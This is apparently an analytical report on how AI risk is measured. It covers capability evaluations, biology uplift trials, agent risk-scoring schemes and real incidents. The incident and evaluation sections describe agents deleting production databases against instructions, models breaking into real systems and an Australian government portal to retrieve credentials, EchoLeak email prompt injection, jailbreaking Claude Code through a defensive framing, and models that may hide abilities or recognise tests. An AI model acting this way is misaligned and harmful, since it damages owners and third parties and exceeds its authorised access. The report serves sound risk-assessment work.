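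The number of flaws a model finds is an unreliable measure of its ability. A developer can raise it by paying for a longer search or choosing neglected software. It could even fall as models improve, because each generation finds some of the easier flaws and software makers then fix them. Counts of raw findings are even less reliable. In Project Glasswing, for example, outsiders could trace only a small fraction of the reported findings to published CVEs. A fixed benchmark avoids most of these problems because every model faces the same flaws, but it can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100 per cent.

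The two counts affect each other in the software that confines an agent. A flaw in a sandbox adds one to the agent's vulnerability count whichever model runs inside it, but it is much more dangerous if the model can find and exploit it. For an agent running on a model like Astra, an assessor should give sandbox flaws far more weight than the plain count does.

### Why tests can miss what a model can do

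Passing a test shows that a model has the ability, at least under the test's conditions. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time, lacked a tool or deliberately held back.

Outside evaluators are particularly likely to miss dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that these evaluators often get only the model's outputs, little technical information and a few days for testing. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Apollo Research each had less than a week to test it. Seeing a model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it, and retraining the model on a narrow task can bring out abilities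 that prompting misses. More time also helps evaluators avoid overstating a danger, because they can repeat surprising results and fix faulty tests.

Even good access to a model doesn't help if the test tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and pursue the wrong measures of success, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

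For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. It wrote the first draft of its summary for the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, and Anthropic could then edit that draft. This arrangement gave METR more evidence than an outside group could have collected in two weeks, but a mistake or omission in the developer's tests can carry over into the independent assessment.

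A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this as a limitation of its analysis. It also lists the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology offers a better test than cyberattack of whether benchmark scores predict harm, because researchers have given beginners access to models and measured what they achieved in the laboratory. By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of planning and troubleshooting experiments. If those scores translated directly into danger, beginners with access to the models should have done far better than beginners without it.

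In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction, using a harmless laboratory virus, on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

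The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them.

| Outcome | With models | Without | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
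| Growing cells, participants who stayed to the end | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five together | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result shows no clear effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Without models, 6.6 per cent of people succeeded. The interval implies a success rate with models of anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the models could have hindered people badly or more than doubled their chances.

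The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results deserve less weight than the main one because Hong and colleagues added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people finished, and the significant result for growing cells excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

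The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

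Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. They clearly overestimated how many people with models would finish. But the ratio between their two predictions, 2.25, is within the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't refute their view of how much models help.

### The same kind of help on a computer

The measured benefit of models was much larger when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is almost exactly the high end of the interval for the laboratory tasks. The studies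 differ in their tasks and measures, and perhaps in their models, but a gap this wide suggests that success on a computer is a poor guide to success in a laboratory.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to one, and those who used the models most were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment.

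Some failures came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

### What the trial can show about newer models

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. All of them were more than a year old by late 2026.

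The trial shows that a model can beat experts on written tests without greatly changing what most beginners achieve in a laboratory in eight weeks. It also makes it unlikely that those models give an average benefit of more than about 2.6 times on similar tasks. It doesn't set an upper limit on the benefit from newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

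Some of the obstacles have probably shrunk since 2025. Better models give wrong sequences less often, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already make fewer of these errors. Keeping cells free of contamination depends more on practice. Progress on only one obstacle could still matter a great deal, because a person has to complete every core task. If 70 per cent of people can grow the cells, 15 per cent of those can assemble the DNA, and half of those can produce the virus, about 5 per cent complete all three. If a better model raises the share who can assemble the DNA to 60 per cent, the total rises to 21 per cent, without any improvement in handling cells. These figures are invented, but they show how a null result could be followed by a large effect within a generation or two of models.

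If the remaining difficulties are mostly manual, however, benchmark scores could keep climbing while success in the laboratory barely improves. Finding out which is happening would require another trial with current models and many more participants.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial takes months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating the uplift of a new model from benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to collect. They define uplift as a ratio:

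U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

They then suggest a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Suppose past trials gave a β of 0.02 for a virology test and 0.01 for a test of following instructions. If a new model scored ten points higher than an earlier one on both tests, its predicted uplift would be 0.3 higher. Developers would save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a set level.

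As written, the formula has no constant term, so it predicts an uplift of zero for a model that scores zero on everything. The prediction should be 1, because a useless model leaves people's performance unchanged. Adding a constant fixes this. A harder problem is that the ratio is infinite when nobody can do the task without AI, and a regression can't use an infinite value. Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the closest scrutiny, but the most alarming results still can't be used to fit the formula.

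The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Estimating the βs requires many trials of the same task with different models, plus benchmark scores for each model. Vaccaro and colleagues haven't estimated any βs. Their review of public studies gives these ratios for the two tasks that Anthropic had tested with several models.

| Task | Model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its own system card | 2.1 |
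| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a later trial | 1.5 |
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 |
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

The first two rows appear to concern the same model. Its benchmark scores are the same in both, so any regression on them must predict the same uplift for both, but the measured ratios differ by 0.6, three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 in the later trial. The virus task has only three results, and almost any three benchmarks could fit those perfectly, including ones unrelated to biology. With 212 benchmarks available for one model, as METR had, a researcher could find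 many formulas that fit past results but give different predictions for the next model.

Once models score 100 per cent on a benchmark, its contribution to the prediction stops growing, although their real ability may keep increasing. The formula would then underestimate uplift for the strongest models, the ones developers most need it for. Researchers would have to keep replacing saturated benchmarks and test the older models from the trials on each new one.

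Even a formula that fitted well would predict uplift only on a safe proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy if its uplift has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the dangerous task, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Elsewhere they ask for 25 per cent, which requires a correlation of 0.5. Researchers can't measure uplift on the dangerous task directly, so they would have to check proxies against other safe tasks and hope that the relationship carries over. How much harm results from uplift also depends on how many people try to cause it, which no benchmark measures. So far, the proposal uses no outcome data of that kind.

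### Harm before and after the cyber thresholds

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, but harmful intrusions had already occurred. OpenAI states that Astra had no part in an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reports that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off at the time as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, one from January 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet.

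These cases were accidents during testing, not deliberate misuse. Evaluators remove safeguards to see a model's full ability, which also makes an escape from the test more dangerous. The cases show that a model below OpenAI's Critical threshold can break into somebody's network. They don't prove that OpenAI set the threshold too high, since it concerns attacks on many well-protected systems.

Evidence that criminals benefited is less direct. Google's counts of exploited flaws and zero-day attacks rose in 2026, as models became better at finding flaws. The timing is consistent with the danger the cyber tests suggested, but the totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. A fair test of the thresholds would compare misuse of models above and below them, adjusting for how many people use each model.

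Developers have also been changing the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its safety policy after Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Even if a revision is an improvement, a developer that wants to know whether its original threshold was a good predictor has to keep applying it to later models. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, which makes this follow-up harder.

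### When low risk depends on limited ability

Ability tests also support claims about a different danger, that a model might act against its developer's wishes. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that this risk was low in the summer of 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on its safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

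The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. If the review's conclusion is right, the case for safety gets weaker as models become more able, unless the other defences improve.

To argue that a model is safe because it can't do something, an evaluator also needs to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR had failed to do that for Mythos 5 in its own tests in June. METR could still cite the mistakes it had seen and the trend across models as reasonable evidence, but a sudden jump in ability, or a model that hid what it could do, would undermine both.

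In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the separate danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to manage. This time METR had extensive access to private data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

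### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

These tests are hard to check against later harm because, unlike weather forecasts, their results can change what happens. When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer restricts the model. If the restrictions work, the harm never happens and the test looks like a false alarm.

Safeguards can hide how well a test predicts harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators test 100 models and ten cross a threshold. Without extra safeguards, four of those ten would contribute to serious harm, as would four of the other 90. The test predicts harm well, since the rates are 40 per cent and about 4 per cent. The developers then add safeguards that prevent nine-tenths of the harm from the ten. The expected rate among them falls to 4 per cent, about the same as among the rest, and a researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that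 the test was worthless.

Defenders of the tests are therefore right that a year without harm after a warning is little evidence that the warning was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so evaluators should accept more false alarms than is usual in research. But the same defence could be made of a test with no predictive value, because its false alarms would look just like prevented harms.

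Researchers can get around this in several ways. If a model scored below the threshold and still caused harm, that counts against the test, since the score triggered no extra safeguards. Researchers can also check records of blocked requests to see whether people were trying to do what the evaluators feared. When an openly downloadable model reaches the same score, its users can remove the safeguards. If the test was right, the predicted kind of harm should then become more common. A trial with the safety filters off, like that of Hong and colleagues, measures what people can achieve when safeguards don't interfere. This kind of trial is currently the clearest check on whether a high score means that people can do more harm. Its first result was that mid-2025 models helped beginners much less than their scores had suggested.

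## Expert scores that combine actions, autonomy and flaws

Many organisations ask experts to rate an agent's tools, independence and flaws, then combine the ratings into a score or a tier. They do this because a trial with hundreds of participants would take too long when they have to decide within a week whether to deploy the agent. The weights reflect the designers' beliefs about danger, and so far the designers have had little outcome data to check those beliefs against.

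### Sixty read-only tools against one payment tool

Banks keep an inventory of the financial models they use and give each one a risk tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, extend this practice to AI agents. They start with the simplest formula for an agent's risk:

R = (I × A) + Σ w·n

I is the impact of a wrong or manipulated output, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The last term adds up the tools, where n is the number of tools in a class and w is the weight of that class.

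| Class of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Internal dashboard |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Generating a draft |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Wire transfer |

Narayanan and Nagaraj reject this formula because a long list of harmless tools can outweigh everything else. Their example is an agent that uses 60 read-only internal tools to index a company's logs and documents. The next table compares it with an invented payment agent whose only tool makes wire transfers, which go through unless a person intervenes before a timeout.

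| Agent | I | A | Tool total | Simple score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer | 2 | 1 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 2 + 30 = 32 | 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 |
| Payment agent | 10 | 2 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

The simple formula ranks the indexer as more dangerous than the payment agent, which can move money. Giving irreversible tools a weight above 12 would reverse the ranking, but adding more dashboards to the indexer could reverse it again.

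The last column uses Narayanan and Nagaraj's bounded version, which caps the tool total at 20 and gives it less weight than impact and autonomy:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(Σ w·n, 20)

This puts the two agents in the right order, but both are still in the lowest of three tiers, because the middle tier starts at 15.2 and the top at 28.5. Agents in the top tier must pass prompt-injection tests before deployment, while those in the lowest need only checks on their outputs. The payment agent could therefore start work without anyone testing whether a planted instruction can make it send money.

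The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier unless its impact and autonomy are low, although Narayanan and Nagaraj state that it never can. An agent with an impact of 5 and autonomy of 3 scores 9 with no tools and 17 with 40 read-only ones, which moves it up a tier. In their example inventory, seven of the 17 agents are a tier higher than they would be without their tools. The cap also hides differences between sets of tools, since 40 internal dashboards and four wire-transfer tools both reach it.

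They chose the cap for a simulation and say that a real institution should calibrate it against operational data. The simulation uses 17 invented agents to show how a failure in one spreads to others that depend on it, so it doesn't support weighting a wire-transfer tool exactly ten times as heavily as a dashboard. Such choices can determine the result. For example, spacing privilege levels differently reversed the attack-surface ranking of two file-transfer servers.

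### An inventory of 13 agents

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, such as its libraries. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose adding a record of what an agent may do, covering its tools, credentials, memory, approval steps and logs. They filled in this record for 13 open-source agents and scored each one out of 100, based on its autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, its memory and any weaknesses in oversight.

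The mean score was 53.5. Seven agents were classed as high-risk because they had both high autonomy and a tool in the upper risk tiers. One of the seven, AutoGPT, was the only agent to score in the High band, at 71.0, and none reached Critical. The other six scored below High, even though the high-risk group and the score use the same ratings of autonomy and tools.

Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again using a second formula with different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but only six of the 13 agents (46 per cent) got the same label from both formulas. With so few agents, the underlying correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Both formulas also use the same records, so the comparison shows how much the weights matter but can't show that either formula is right.

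In the study, AgentRiskBOM makes 100 per cent of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5 per cent for an ordinary software bill of materials. A category counts as visible if the record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice it. "Unsafe external action", for example, needs fields for a tool's side effects and for approval steps. Dutta and Moharir chose both the 14 categories and the fields, so the high figure is unsurprising.

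That figure would also be 100 per cent whether or not any of the 13 agents had ever caused harm. An insurance form with a line for every hazard is more complete than one that covers only fire, but an insurer can't use that completeness to predict which houses will burn down. Dutta and Moharir accept this limit and describe their risk scenarios as a test of coverage.

The record's ability to reveal changes is better supported. Dutta and Moharir altered the 13 records in 33 ways, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every change. The test was easy because the software only had to compare structured fields. Still, a company could use such a check to catch an update that widens an agent's powers, if someone keeps the record accurate.

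### When the worst rating sets the tier

An average can hide one serious danger among many minor ones. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid this by letting the worst rating decide. An assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and data sensitivity. The agent's tier is then:

- High if any rating is 3 or the agent is fully autonomous.
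- Medium if the highest rating is 2.
- Low if every rating is 1.

The framework also has a rule about the average rating, but this rule never changes the tier because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one rating of 2, which already makes the agent Medium.

Liu and colleagues give illustrative ratings for seven types of agent, with four rated High, three Medium and none Low. Even a coding assistant that only suggests text for a developer to accept is rated Medium, although elsewhere they expect this kind of tool to be Low. If agents are rarely rated Low, the ratings give a company little help in deciding which ones to leave alone.

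Agents that make payments score Medium, while a system that answers questions scores High because it may read regulated data. This order seems to come from a mistake in the ratings. The framework reserves a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", but the payment agents get a 1 for authority to act, the rating for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would have made them High. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently, and here they appear to have departed from their own definitions.

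### The OWASP scoring system

None of these three schemes includes software flaws. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw. The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. It raises the flaw's CVSS severity score according to the kind of agent that contains it:

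uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum determines what share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 is added as uplift. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if there is no known way to exploit it. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

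Take the coding assistant that reads email, writes files and runs commands. One of its flaws lets an outsider overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Suppose this flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.5. The table gives ratings from a lenient assessor and a strict one, and both sets are defensible under OWASP's definitions.

| Factor | Lenient | Strict | Basis for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 | Whether the owner's computer is a critical system |
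| Tools | 1 | 1 | It can run any command |
| Natural-language control | 1 | 1 | Ordinary text directs its actions |
| Use of context | 0.5 | 1 | Whether email and files are narrow or broad signals |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | 1 | How well its guardrails limit variation |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 | How much its logs explain |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0 | It always uses the owner's account |
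| Work with other agents | 0 | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 1 | 1 | It can write and run code |
| **Sum** | **5.5** | **7.5** | |

With no mitigation, the scores are:

lenient: 7.5 + (2.5 × 0.55 × 0.97) = 8.8

strict: 7.5 + (2.5 × 0.75 × 0.97) = 9.3

OWASP's bands label 8.8 High and 9.3 Critical, so four half-point disagreements are enough to change the label.

Removing the command tool changes the score less than that. Even if the lenient assessor then lowers the tools rating to 0.5 and the self-modification rating to 0, the score falls only from 8.8 to 8.5. Every factor has the same weight, so access to powerful tools counts no more than long-term memory. The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. If the lenient assessor decides the assistant's protections are strong, the score falls from 8.8 to 5.9.

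Mild flaws get the largest uplifts because their scores start furthest below 10. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the biggest uplift goes to an online assistant rated 0 for tools, whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. An agent with access to internal code-generation tools rises only from 9.4 to 9.9. This is partly because OWASP tells assessors to consider the systems an agent can reach through its tools when they calculate the CVSS score, so tool access has already raised the starting score.

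OWASP reads a large uplift as a sign that the owner should restrict the agent, because patching the flaw alone won't help much. This advice is sensible, but the AIVSS scores separate the examples poorly. CVSS rates the ten examples from Low to Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High. A compromised library that lets an attacker take over one computer scores 9.7, which is higher than the 9.2 for an agent that shuts down a city's water supply.

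Data could test the arguments behind some of the numbers. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit on mitigation provisional and plans to calibrate it using experience from real deployments. It sets the default threat multiplier close to 1, arguing that attackers can turn a demonstration against an agent into a real attack almost immediately. This may be true of prompt injection, which needs only text. In Allodi and Massacci's older data on ordinary software, however, attackers had used very few of the flaws with published demonstration code.

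OWASP warns assessors not to average scores or read much into the difference between 9.4 and 9.7, because the scores only indicate rank. But the formula adds ten ratings as if half a point always represented the same amount of danger.

### Whether the experts agree with each other and with the record

An obvious way to test a scoring scheme is to have several people score the same agents separately. The papers on the bounded formula, AgentRiskBOM and ARC report no such test. In Stein's study of MCP tools, experts and a language model agreed only weakly on whether a tool was general-purpose. OWASP's assessors may also disagree, because they have to make a similar judgement when they decide whether an agent's tools are broad or tightly limited.

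The three papers don't compare scores with later incidents either. Some figures elsewhere describe only how a scheme's own scores relate to one another, though they look like evidence that the scores predict incidents. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how good their defences were. They report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76 per cent of the variation in possible damage, but they rated possible damage themselves. Their estimate that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 also rests on their own scores.

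OWASP (2026) made one comparison between expert opinion and real events in its August ranking of risks to language-model applications. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes carried about 75 per cent of the weight and incident data the rest. The data set had 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Leaks of sensitive information ranked second, with votes and incidents closely matched. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In a statement published by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, a leader of the AIVSS project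 and co-founder of the security company Zenity, said that expert judgement matched the incident record most clearly on this risk.

Excessive agency is the listed item most like a measure of available actions, so the agreement slightly favours such measures. But the comparison covers kinds of risk rather than individual agents, so it can't show whether the agents with the most permissions had the most incidents. The voters may also have known about many of the incidents when they voted, which makes this a weak test of whether they could predict incidents.

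OWASP argues that the mismatch on prompt injection exists because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but experts could give the same explanation for any risk they had overrated, a problem that also applies to warnings from dangerous-capability evaluations. Another possible explanation is that incident reports often name the result, such as a data leak, but omit the planted text that caused it.

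### The case for scoring anyway

Scores can be useful before anyone has validated the weights. To rate impact, a reviewer has to think about what would happen if the payment tool went wrong. Counting tools or flaws doesn't require this. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the business owner to assign the impact rating and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it, so that specific people are accountable for it. Written rules also make mistakes in the scoring easier to find, because anyone can check the payment agents' ratings against the ARC definitions. They couldn't do this if an expert simply called an agent "high risk".

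Expert scores become a problem when a decision depends on a small difference between them. A company that blocked every agent with a flaw scoring 9.0 or more would block the coding assistant if it hired the strict assessor and approve it if it hired the lenient one. It could reduce this problem by having several people score each agent, reporting the range of scores, and checking whether reasonable changes to the weights alter the ranking of agents.

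A complicated scheme should also have to outperform a simple rule, such as flagging every agent that can take an irreversible action without approval. Researchers could apply both to the same agents and see which better predicted later incidents. If the simple rule did as well, the scheme's ten ratings and two multipliers would add work without improving prediction.

### What official texts ask for

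Official texts usually require a risk assessment without saying how to score it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for obliging organisations to assess risks while offering little guidance on how to break down an aim such as accuracy or fairness into things an evaluator can measure. It adds that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and that almost all of them only name the risks.

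Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate their method with published tests in which an early version of GPT-4 revealed private email addresses in 0, 51 or 84 per cent of trials, depending on whether it had first seen no examples of such leaks, one example or three. The method converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale with a maximum of 5, then uses the worst to give a grade of E. Unlike the leak rates, which are measured, the boundaries between severities are a matter of judgement, and Galdon Clavell's team describes them as a first-pass calibration.

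The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, covers a model's capabilities (its own abilities), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting lets it do). The affordances include much of what a list of available actions would record. None of the three is a count of software flaws. Flaw counts and severity scores are used in ordinary cybersecurity guidance, such as the US government's former advice to set patching priorities by CVSS.

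A developer can test a model's abilities but can't know every tool that customers will later connect to it. A bank that deploys an agent therefore has to assess the agent's affordances itself. According to Liu and colleagues, the main US guidance on financial models, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. For now, a bank that wants to tier its agents has to choose its own formula and weights.

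## What reported incidents show

Designers of risk scores have lacked data on real outcomes, and incident reports are the most direct source of it. The seven cases below cover agent errors, a hijacked agent, deliberate misuse, an exploited flaw in agent software, and two break-ins that nobody intended. They were chosen for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of incident is.

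### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, class the agent as semi-autonomous, because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that the user had given it. (This is a different Kumar from the one who scanned MCP servers.)

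No known CVE was involved, and deleting a database takes very little skill. A list of the actions available to the agent would have shown that it could change the database.

A similar loss at PocketOS in April 2026 is harder to judge, because the account is short and comes from a security company. Hartmann reports in *What AI Agents Are and How to Classify What's on Your Estate* that the agent found an overprivileged access token in a code repository and used it to delete a production database in nine seconds. An assessor listing the agent's tools would have recorded "runs commands", but would have had to find the token to know that those commands could delete the database.

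Hartmann blames the agent's access rather than its autonomy, since a person had approved its work. This is only partly convincing because the approval covered a whole period of work. If the deletion had needed separate approval, someone could have refused it.

### A hijacked assistant and an exploited agent builder

EchoLeak, from June 2025, is a well-known example of a hijacked agent, although it has no recorded losses. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send private data to an attacker. The user didn't have to click anything in the email, only to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it. A paper about the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar, HN and colleagues classify it as a demonstration rather than actual harm.

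An assessor could easily have listed Copilot's access to private files and to email from strangers. How data could get out was less obvious, because it left through content that loads automatically when Copilot displays an answer. The case also scores low on autonomy, since Copilot was only answering a question, so a scheme that multiplies impact by autonomy would have rated it less dangerous.

Stein cites cases in which criminals hijacked other agents for profit, manipulating them into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

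A published flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, led to attacks. A function meant to check users' code would also run code sent by someone who hadn't logged in. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, became public in April 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities about a month later. The attacks on Langflow that VulnCheck observed ended in stolen passwords and cryptocurrency mining, though they may not have used this flaw.

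Both measures would have picked out Langflow, because it had a serious CVE and running code is one of its main functions. The CVE was more useful to an owner because it identified the problem, that strangers could also run code on it, and came with a fix.

### Espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the tasks as defensive security work. Stein cites cyber espionage in 2025 as an example of criminals and spies misusing general-purpose tools for running code.

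The attack didn't depend on a flaw in the agent's software, and the victims weren't the agent's owners. Almost every coding agent can run code and reach a network, so a list of the actions each agent can take would not have singled this one out. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that is right, the model's ability was the most important factor. Some outside security researchers doubted the figure, partly because the attackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available tools.

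### Two break-ins during testing

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. The Australian government also said the agent reached both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports.

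The model was assigned to find and analyse public information. An assessor using NIST's functional taxonomy would probably have listed its web access under perception, the class for tools that only read. However, the model found a way into somebody else's server through the web and ran commands there. An agent's list of actions is therefore not a fixed limit on what it can do if its model can break into other systems and use what it finds there.

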